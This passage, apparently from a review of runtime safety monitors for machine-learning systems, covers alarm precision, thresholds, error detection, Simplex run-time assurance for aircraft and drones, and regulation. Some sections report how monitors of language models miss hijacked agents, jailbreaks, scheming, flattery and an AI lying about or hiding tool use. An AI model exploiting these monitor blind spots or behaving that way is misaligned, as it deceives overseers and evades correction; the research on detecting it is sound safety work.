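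The gain is modest, since even the faster alarms came 160 and 220 steps after the limit. On the language task, a better second model led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the image test, a monitor that used no correct labels never raised an alarm.

### Changes that the inputs do not show

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is in use, so engineers monitor changes in the inputs or predictions instead. This method cannot detect a concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change.

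All the data that a monitor without labels reads then keeps the same distribution, so the monitor raises alarms exactly as often as it would without a shift. Its detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate, whatever the window size and whichever test it uses.

Without labels, a monitor can estimate the error rate only by making an assumption, such as that the network's probabilities are still accurate. Under that assumption, if the largest probability for each input averages 0.9, about 10% of the answers should be wrong. But a shift can make the network overconfident, and then the estimate is too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to check.

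Even with labels, the average error rate can hide a change that affects few cases. In the earlier example of a traffic law that reclassifies people on electric scooters, suppose these riders appear in 2% of the images and the network now gets all of those images wrong. The error rate rises by at most 2 percentage points, so a monitor with a tolerance of 5 points raises no alarm. To detect the problem, developers would have to track errors on scooter riders separately.

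## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring how many errors a monitor catches

When errors are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a network gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 outputs, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 wrong ones but also raises an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, point to an error.

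Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

Catching every error would raise the precision in this example only from 15% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%. Axelsson (1999) used the same reasoning in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins.

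A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Of the 9,415 outputs that the monitor accepts, only ten are wrong, so the error rate among accepted outputs falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether that is worth 495 false alarms depends on what happens after each alarm. A false alarm may do little harm if it only makes a person check the output, but it does more if it triggers an emergency stop on a motorway.

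A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 87.9% and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If attackers hijack 2% of the agents' runs, it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If they hijack 0.1%, its precision (the share of alarms that are true) is 0.4%. Precision also depends on the harmless runs. With 2% of runs hijacked, it is 11.7% if the harmless runs are all ordinary ones, but 3.9% if they are all hard to tell from attacks.

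A monitor can do more harm than good even when most of its alarms are right. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a break-even false alarm rate for monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems to be failing. In one test, the robot failed in 13.7% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 7.25%. By the formula above, about two thirds of its alarms were right, but its false alarm rate was still far above the break-even rate of 1.01%.

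### Thresholds from normal data

Developers who have no examples of what they want to detect can still control false alarms by setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of the scores for normal data lie above it, as several of the monitors described earlier do. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that normal data alone are not enough to weigh false alarms against missed detections. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that guaranteeing the detection of failures requires either examples of failure or assumptions about how the data will shift.

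*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) and many other papers set the threshold so that the monitor detects 95% of abnormal examples, then report the false alarm rate. A developer without abnormal examples can't find that threshold.

Setting a threshold also requires enough normal data. If a robot has completed five calibration runs, the next successful run has a one in six chance of getting a higher alarm score than all of them. Even a threshold at the highest recorded score allows a false alarm rate of about 17%, and keeping the rate to 10% requires at least nine runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) used five calibration runs on a real robot, and so gives no false alarm rate for that robot.

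Developers must also decide what counts as one false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe text as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. This is stricter than counting per token, because a monitor that raises false alarms on only 1% of harmless tokens could still interrupt most long answers.

Updating the threshold during use can keep it current, but it can also cause the monitor to miss most failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* simulated a monitor that updated its threshold after every attempt, including failed ones. The threshold adjusted to failures as if they were normal, so the monitor flagged only 29.4% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. When it updated only after successful attempts, it flagged 94.1% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 8.2%. Updating this way requires knowing which attempts succeeded, and false alarm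 rates still rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of drift combined.

Without such labels, a monitor has to rely on its own classifications. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that store the inputs that look most foreign as examples of foreign data. If few inputs are foreign, the detector stores normal ones by mistake and then rates similar normal inputs as more foreign. In the worst conditions, the AUROC fell 16 percentage points below that of the same detector without updates, and the false alarm rate could end up far from the rate it was set to.

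### Tuning for an unknown threat

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether other data can help developers choose a threshold for a threat they have not foreseen. They used 24 monitors, one for each combination of three sets of training images, two networks and four types of monitor. They exposed each monitor to nine threats: three sets of images from new classes, three changes such as blur, and three deliberate attacks. They counted an alarm as right only if the network's answer was wrong.

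For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of data:

- ordinary images only, including some that the network got wrong
- ordinary images and examples of the threat itself
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

Tuning also requires a measure of success. They began with the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

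F1 = 2 × precision × D / (precision + D)

In 116 of 864 trials, this led to a threshold that rejected every image. The cause was tuning data with too many errors. If the network is wrong on 80% of the images, rejecting everything gives a precision of 80%, a detection rate of 100% and an impressive F1 of 89%. Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples of the rarer kind until right and wrong answers were roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean:

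g-mean = √(D × (1 − F))

Rejecting everything makes F equal to 1, so the g-mean is zero.

Examples of the threat itself gave the best thresholds, as expected. But developers who had such examples would normally train the network on them, so this result is of little help against unexpected threats. Examples of other threats were not an adequate substitute. Adding the real threat to the other eight made no significant difference, probably because the other threats' examples outnumbered its own. For developers who don't know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on ordinary images with the g-mean.

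They illustrate this with a Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 network under attack, a case they picked because the choice of tuning data made a large difference. The AUROC is 84.8% in every row, since only the threshold changes:

| Tuning data | Measure | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | F1, balanced | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary images and this attack | F1, balanced | 90.9% | 31.9% |
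| Ordinary images and other threats | F1, balanced | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary images | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary images and this attack | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary images and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

The other threats ranged from barely visible attacks to drastic changes that the network handled well, so the scores for right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped. The best threshold for the mixture therefore worked poorly for this attack.

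A weakness of this recommendation is that the g-mean gives detection and false alarms equal weight, however rare errors are. The threshold in the fourth row catches 90.9% of errors, but if only 1% of a deployed network's answers were wrong, its precision would be under 3%. The usual rule is to set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of the network's correct answers. Dang and colleagues found that this rule caught fewer errors and did worse on both F1 and the g-mean. But it limits false alarms to about 5% of correct answers as long as the data don't shift, which may matter more where errors are rare.

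### Errors caught and foreign inputs spotted

Dang and colleagues scored their monitors by how well they caught the network's mistakes. Many researchers instead score monitors by how well they separate foreign images from familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that the second test is an unnecessary substitute for the first. Researchers have labelled images and can run the network on them, so they can directly count the errors a monitor catches.

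To find out how misleading the substitute is, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and paired each training set with nine foreign datasets of the three kinds that Dang and colleagues later used. This gave 27 foreign datasets and, with two network designs (DenseNet and ResNet), 54 cases.

They first simulated a perfect detector of foreign images. No such detector exists, but they could do this because they knew where each image came from. On new classes, its median detection rate for the network's errors was below 93%, so in at least half the cases it missed more than 7% of them. Its detection rate was even lower on altered images and attacks.

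The missing errors are those that the network makes on familiar images. The network in their brightness experiment classifies 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. If it were tested on 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from new classes, it would make 630 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the others, because it has no correct answer available for a new class. A perfect detector of foreign images would catch 94% of all these errors. If the foreign images were instead ordinary ones at triple brightness, the network would get 55.2% of them right, so more than half of the detector's alarms would be false, and it would catch 88% of the errors.

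Even these figures overstate the detector's usefulness, because half of the images in the example are foreign. If only one image in a hundred came from a new class, 10,000 images would contain 100 errors on foreign images and about 620 on ordinary ones. The perfect detector would catch only the 100 errors on foreign images, or about 14% of the total.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, Henzinger and colleagues' boxes, the largest softmax probability, the energy score, and each of the last two combined with ReAct. The ranking depended on whether the task was to catch the network's errors or to spot foreign images. The boxes caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at spotting foreign images. ReAct's advantage was also clearer at catching errors. The boxes need no threshold, but for the other monitors Guérin and colleagues chose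 the threshold with the best F1 in hindsight, so those monitors would probably do worse in deployment.

A monitor meant to catch errors should be built only from training images that the network classifies correctly, whereas one meant to recognize familiar images can use all of them. The ResNet misclassified only 127 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but a few outliers can make a box much larger. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the boxes' average detection rate from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

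### Failures without labelled examples

Developers can count only the errors for which they have labels. They have no labels for kinds of failure that nobody has anticipated, but a monitor can still detect that an input is unfamiliar.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how much this helps with language models. They trained a guard model, which is a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of failure. They then added two measures of unfamiliarity. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model trained on safe conversations. The combined score is

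score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity

They made λ as large as they could without reducing the detection of known dangers, and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations caused an alarm. These are the detection rates for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
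| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The average over these seven kinds rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, also include dangers of the kind the guard model was trained on. The gain is useful, but three of the seven kinds of failure still go almost undetected. In another comparison, a guard model with 1.5 billion weights and a measure of unfamiliarity did at least as well as a model about 20 times larger without that measure.

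The added measures can cause many false alarms on harmless but unusual conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with both measures flagged 97.8%. The 1% limit on false alarms had held only for conversations like those used to set it. With the Mahalanobis distance as the only addition, the false alarm rate was 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut that rate to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. This fix needs few examples, but someone first has to notice each new kind of harmless conversation that the detector wrongly flags.

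In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) combine the two aims for image classifiers by using two thresholds. The system accepts an answer only if the image seems familiar enough and the largest softmax probability is high enough. They score it with an F1 that rewards accepting correct answers. On a CIFAR-100 network, the best second score raised F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% when the foreign images were clearly different, but only from 67.4% to 67.7% when they resembled the training set. They chose both thresholds in hindsight, so adding a second threshold could never lower F1.

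Thresholds chosen in advance did worse than the best ones found in hindsight. Li and colleagues tuned a pair of thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then tested the pair with handwritten digits instead. Its F1 was 26.0%, compared with 31.9% for the best pair on the digits. The best threshold for the softmax probability was 0.93 with CIFAR-10 and 0.37 with the digits.

Researchers can use unfamiliar inputs as a warning sign and still judge a monitor by the errors it catches. Guérin and colleagues object to using foreign images as the measure of success, but they recommend including them when researchers count errors. Feng and colleagues take a similar approach with language models, where their monitors check for unfamiliarity but are judged by the unsafe conversations they catch.

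### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting errors still treats all errors alike. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than mistaking one speed limit for a slightly lower one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore measure what happens to the whole system. Engineers first define a safety score, which is low if an output leads to an accident, and a progress score for how well the system does its job. Three averages over all inputs then describe the monitor:

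safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. In the simplest case, every error is equally dangerous and every needless alarm equally costly. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. Dividing by the network's error rate e connects them with the usual measures:

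detection rate = safety gain / e

false alarm rate = availability cost / (1 − e)

Guerin and colleagues show how far the simple count can be from the effect on the system. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and a network has to detect the person so that the car can brake. The monitor checks the image contrast and looks for detections that appear out of nowhere. If it raises an alarm, the car stops for the rest of the run. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare:

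| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors, counted by image, with a false alarm rate of about 9% per image. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because a run has 220 images and a single false alarm ends it.

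A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another of their experiments, a drone that has lost its position must choose a landing place in a city. The monitor checks each candidate, and if it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured on individual candidates, but only about a third when measured on where the drone would land, because rejecting a good landing place may leave only worse ones.

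### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the simple form of these measures to compare three monitors on the same runway network. An image has to pass all three in sequence. The first checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone, the second checks brightness and three other image properties, and the third checks whether the network's activations lie inside boxes recorded from correct detections.

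The network is a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. The predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 70%, measured as in the lidar experiments, instead of the usual 50%. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

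The last column follows from the others. It gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accept:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
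| Cone and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Cone and boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and boxes | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they still accepted 10.5% of all images despite the network getting them wrong. They also rejected 31.1% of all images despite the network getting them right. The combined safety gain was nearly the sum of the separate monitors' gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another.

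The last column is less encouraging, because the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images but caught only 48% of the errors. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors. A pilot who relied only on accepted images would see the error rate fall from 20.2% to 17.7%, and the activation boxes alone give nearly the same error rate while rejecting a quarter as many images. The fact that the monitors' gains nearly add up is also weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern.

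This comparison is somewhat unfair to the landing cone because availability cost counts an alarm as a mistake whenever the network finds the runway, even if the aircraft has left the cone.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The landing-cone monitor can't react to this, so they tested only the other two. These are some of the results for the monitor of image properties:

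| Damage | Network wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, weakest | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 0.2% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 5.3% |
| Fog, weakest | 24.2% | 8.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 60.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 80.6% |

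A monitor can achieve a residual hazard of zero by raising an alarm on every image. The residual hazard was zero in six of the 15 tests. In five of those, the monitor rejected every image. In the sixth, which had the weakest noise, it rejected 31.9% + 67.9% = 99.8% of the images, all but about four of the 2,212.

With medium frosted blur, the monitor did worse than random rejection would have, rejecting about 16% of the images the network got wrong but 22% of those it got right.

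With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the activation boxes caught only about 6% of these errors. This is probably because the monitor checks the activations behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to check when the network reports no runway.

Dario and colleagues argue for keeping a separate check on the input and running it first, because heavy damage to an image can disable a monitor that depends on the network, while a check on the image itself still works. They also consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because these are rare. If one image in a hundred had the weakest noise, rejecting all the noisy images would reduce availability by less than 0.7%. But the check also wrongly rejected 15% of the undamaged images, which would make up most of the images in flight.

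Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They scored each image separately, so the experiment does not show how many landings would fail. An aircraft takes many images while landing, and the effect of losing four in ten depends on whether the rejected images are scattered or consecutive, and on what the aircraft does without them.

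## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm protects nobody unless a safe action follows in time.

### Reaction time

In the earlier example of a monitor that needs five bad frames from a camera delivering ten a second, a car at 50 km/h travelled about seven metres before it started to brake. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the distance is

5 / 10 × 20 = 10 metres

Braking takes a further v² / 2b metres, where v is the speed and b the deceleration. For a hard stop on a dry road, b is 8 metres per second squared, so the braking distance is 25 metres and the total is 35 metres.

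A car that braked at once for a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead would stop with five metres to spare. If the network misses the pedestrian, the monitored car brakes only over the last 20 metres and hits them at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) = 8.9 metres a second, or about 32 km/h.

Engineers can shorten the delay by requiring fewer bad frames, but this causes more false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, requiring one bad frame produces six false alarms a minute, while requiring two in a row would produce about one every 17 minutes if the frames were independent. But glare that spoils one frame usually spoils the next, so the real rate with two frames would be higher.

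### Possible responses

The mildest response is to reject one output and keep using the last accepted one. A landing aircraft can briefly estimate its position from its speed and heading. This response fails when the monitors reject several images in a row. Fog can last for the whole approach, and the runway monitors may then reject every image. If they rejected each image independently with a probability of 40.8%, the chance of five consecutive rejections would be only about 1%.

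Rejecting the output may be enough for a chatbot, but not for a car, which keeps moving while its computer has no valid picture of the road.

The system can also switch to another sensor. This fails if the same conditions disturb both sensors, as dense fog can for a camera and a lidar. It also fails if the second sensor can't provide the information needed, such as when a laser detects an obstacle but can't show whether it is a pedestrian.

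Slowing down makes every later response easier. At 15 metres a second instead of 20, the car in the example needs 21.6 metres to react and stop instead of 35. The car has to slow down before the emergency, though, so this response works best with a monitor that detects poor conditions in general. Slowing down doesn't help an aircraft that is already flying close to its minimum speed.

Handing over to a person works if that person is alert and has enough time. In some of the Tesla crashes under investigation, the alert came only just before impact. UN Regulation No. 157, which sets approval requirements for automated lane keeping, gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a manoeuvre to stop itself, unless the danger is more urgent. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time, and the automated system has to keep driving safely throughout.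 A handover is therefore suitable when the car nears the end of its operational design domain, but not when the network has just missed a pedestrian.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a planned test of a neural network that flies an aircraft alongside another one. An automatic monitor intervenes to stop the aircraft from colliding or leaving the permitted area, and a safety pilot on board can take control at any time. A safety pilot is better placed to take over than a driver who has come to trust the car, because the pilot's whole job is to watch for trouble.

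Stopping is safe for an aircraft taxiing on an empty runway, but it can be dangerous in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. Frequent needless stops also greatly reduce the system's availability.

Retraining the network helps only on later journeys. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for failures of an experimental Boeing network in a flight simulator and used the results to retrain it. This removed several kinds of failure and improved the taxiing overall. But retraining changes the network's activations, so engineers have to rebuild any monitor that stores activation patterns or ranges. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess its impact, and how they correct the cause.

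### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can combine a network they cannot verify with a simple controller they can verify. In this design, known as Simplex, the network normally controls the system, and a switch transfers control to the simple controller when the network is about to do something dangerous. The simple controller may only be able to brake or fly level, but engineers can prove that it does so correctly.

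The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Let R be the set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe. It is not enough for the present state to be in R, because the network stays in control until the next check. The rule is therefore:

leave the network in control only if every state it could reach before the next check is in R

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of the distance s and the speed v. Let b be the deceleration when braking, c the strongest acceleration the network could command, and Δ the time until a switch can take effect. In the worst case, the network accelerates for the whole of that time. It may keep control only if

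s ≥ vΔ + cΔ²/2 + (v + cΔ)² / 2b

With v = 20, b = 8, c = 2 and Δ = 0.1 seconds, the limit is 27.5 metres. If the monitor needs half a second, the limit rises to 37.8 metres. A slower monitor therefore has to intervene earlier, including in many cases where the network would have braked in time.

The calculation assumes that the switch has accurate values of s and v. This is reasonable when the network is only a controller and other instruments measure the state. But if the network itself measures the distance, its error carries over into the switch's calculation. The switch then needs a separate measurement, or some other sign that the network has become unreliable.

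The standards organization ASTM published a version of this architecture for aircraft as F3269. iTeh Standards' *ASTM F3269-21* lists the architecture's parts as an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. ASTM (2021) presents the method as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before use that each component is safe enough.

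### The taxiing demonstration

In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer and colleagues applied this standard to a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. They built the system on a Boeing test platform with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and the steering follows that estimate. The safety system has to keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping it unnecessarily.

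Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors. Three of them estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
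| Inertial | Adds up the measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after an intervention |

The monitors also correct one another. A position calculated by adding up velocities drifts as small errors accumulate, so the vision monitor resets the GPS position when it finds the line. The inertial monitor drifts too and starts from the best estimate the other two can provide.

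A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a component called the contingency manager issues one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network in control. SLOW reduces the speed, which shortens the stopping distance and allows more time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' outputs to become more certain. HALT stops the aircraft.

The contingency manager uses both the aircraft's current position and the position where it would stop. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres from the centreline, drifting outwards at 0.5 metres a second, and needs four seconds to stop. If the drift falls steadily to zero during braking, the aircraft stops 4 metres from the centreline. The manager has to compare that distance with the limit, because an aircraft that starts braking only at the limit will stop beyond it.

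Cofer and colleagues automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both components meet those specifications. They also used a verification tool to check that the parts of the architecture fit together. The proofs cover the switching logic but not the network, and they can't guarantee that the GPS signal is accurate.

To test the system, the researchers deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. When monitors were included, the system intervened with SLOW or HALT and maintained safety. Cofer describes these outcomes in words and videos but does not report the number of runs, the rate of needless stops or the largest distance from the centreline. The demonstration shows that the architecture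 can catch a defect of this kind, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the architecture would fail.

GPS and a line detector can also locate the centreline, but Cofer explains that the aircraft uses the neural network for performance and relies on the monitors for safety. A rough estimate of the centreline may be enough to keep the aircraft on a wide runway, even if it is too rough for good steering. Cofer lists as a potential problem that engineers may not always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For example, nobody has found an equivalent of GPS for a pedestrian detector.

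*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later project on avoiding mid-air collisions, which used a test aircraft with two planners, one neural and one conventional. The safety system predicted the paths of the test aircraft and the other aircraft, checked whether each plan kept them far enough apart, and selected which plan to fly. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Separately, a verifier found that the neural planner did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which is the kind of fault that switching planners is meant to contain.

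Boeing has continued to work on automated taxiing. Boeing (2025) describes tests with NASA of a system that steers an aircraft from the gate to the runway while pilots constantly monitor it, as they would an autopilot.

### Plans that keep a fallback reachable

A fallback can create new dangers. A delivery drone that lands whenever its camera fails may land on a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore change how the vehicle moves before any alarm, so that a safe fallback is always available.

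They first define a recovery set, which contains states where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely without the network. For the drone, this could be every position on the ground away from the road. At each time step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses only measurements that remain accurate when the network fails. The two plans must meet three conditions:

- The fallback plan stays within the safety limits despite wind and the network's ordinary errors.
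- It reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.
- Both plans begin with the same action.

Because the plans share their first action, if the alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle has already completed the first step of the fallback plan. It can then carry out the rest, which the planner has already checked.

In a simulation, two drones with perfect monitors each had to cross a road where landing was forbidden. One slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan to reach the far side even if its camera failed. The other used an ordinary planner, which looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, and it crash-landed in the forbidden area. Since both monitors were perfect, the difference came from the planning.

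The researchers then tested an imperfect monitor on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but during the tests the weather could turn to rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires knowing only the aircraft's speed. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The network's estimate counted as faulty if it was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.

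To set the threshold, they made 100 calibration runs and recorded the alarm score at the first faulty estimate in each run that had one. They chose a threshold that only a share δ of these scores fell below. Taking one score per run avoids the problem that neighbouring frames depend on one another. If m runs contained a fault, the probability of missing a fault in a new run is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + d

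where d is the distance, in the sense of d(P, Q) from the earlier bound on test error, between the conditions at the moment of failure in calibration and in use. To keep the total at 5% with d = 0, developers need at least 20 runs in which the network fails.

In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, with almost no false alarms even when the limit was 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left it, and the other stops were unnecessary. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief shower would end the taxi run. The guarantee also weakens if the weather in use differs from that during calibration, because d is then greater than zero.

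### A slow decision after a fast alarm

An unfamiliar object may be harmless, so stopping is not always the best response. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) pairs a fast anomaly monitor with a language model. The monitor turns a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from earlier flights. If the new vector is unlike any of them, the language model chooses between continuing and one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

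The drone keeps moving while the language model works. The table shows average times measured with a small computer on board and the language models running remotely, along with the distance the drone would cover at 2.5 metres a second:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene and checking it | 0.05 s | 0.1 m |
| Decision by GPT-3.5, with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 8 m |
| Decision by GPT-4, with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 47 m |

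The planner therefore assumes a maximum response time. It computes a path to each fallback and requires all these paths to be identical until that time has passed. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, so it can still reach any fallback when the answer arrives.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. The 2023 planner, which does not allow for the delay, did so in 23%, and a planner that looked for a fallback only after the danger was detected did so in 15%. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, half the average the researchers measured for GPT-3.5. With a longer limit, the drone would have to fly more cautiously. The paper leaves open what the drone should do if the answer comes too late.

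A wrong decision could still let the drone continue into danger, even if it carries out every decision perfectly. In a separate test on written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 with written reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones.

### Rules and guidance

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has proposed guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Valentin and colleagues, the guidance identifies three things to monitor: the model's input, its output and its internal "situation representation". They interpret the last as the features that a network computes between input and output, and they describe the technical means of providing such evidence as an open problem. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer still has to convince the regulator that an aircraft is safe.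 Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that EASA and Boeing have also worked together on taxiing tests to establish what the requirements should be.

Valentin and colleagues give the safety target for transport aircraft as at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. If a network made a catastrophic error once every thousand hours, a monitor and fallback that missed 5% of these errors would reduce the rate to one every 20,000 hours, still far above the target. In 2023, Cofer expected that small networks with a few numerical inputs could be the first to meet the strictest requirements, and that complex networks, such as those for vision, could not yet meet them.

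ASTM F3269 and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) are both voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800 is the main international document on AI safety in road vehicles. It extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI components and covers protective measures in the design as well as measures during operation, when manufacturers check whether their safety argument still holds. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before a full standard. A manufacturer can use ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence of good practice.

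The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. They must also design the system to log events automatically and to let the people overseeing it notice anomalies and stop it. Organizations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. The Act does not prescribe a monitor that checks each output or reads activations. Regularly reviewing logged errors could help providers meet the duty to analyse performance, but the review would happen too late to stop a car in response to an error.

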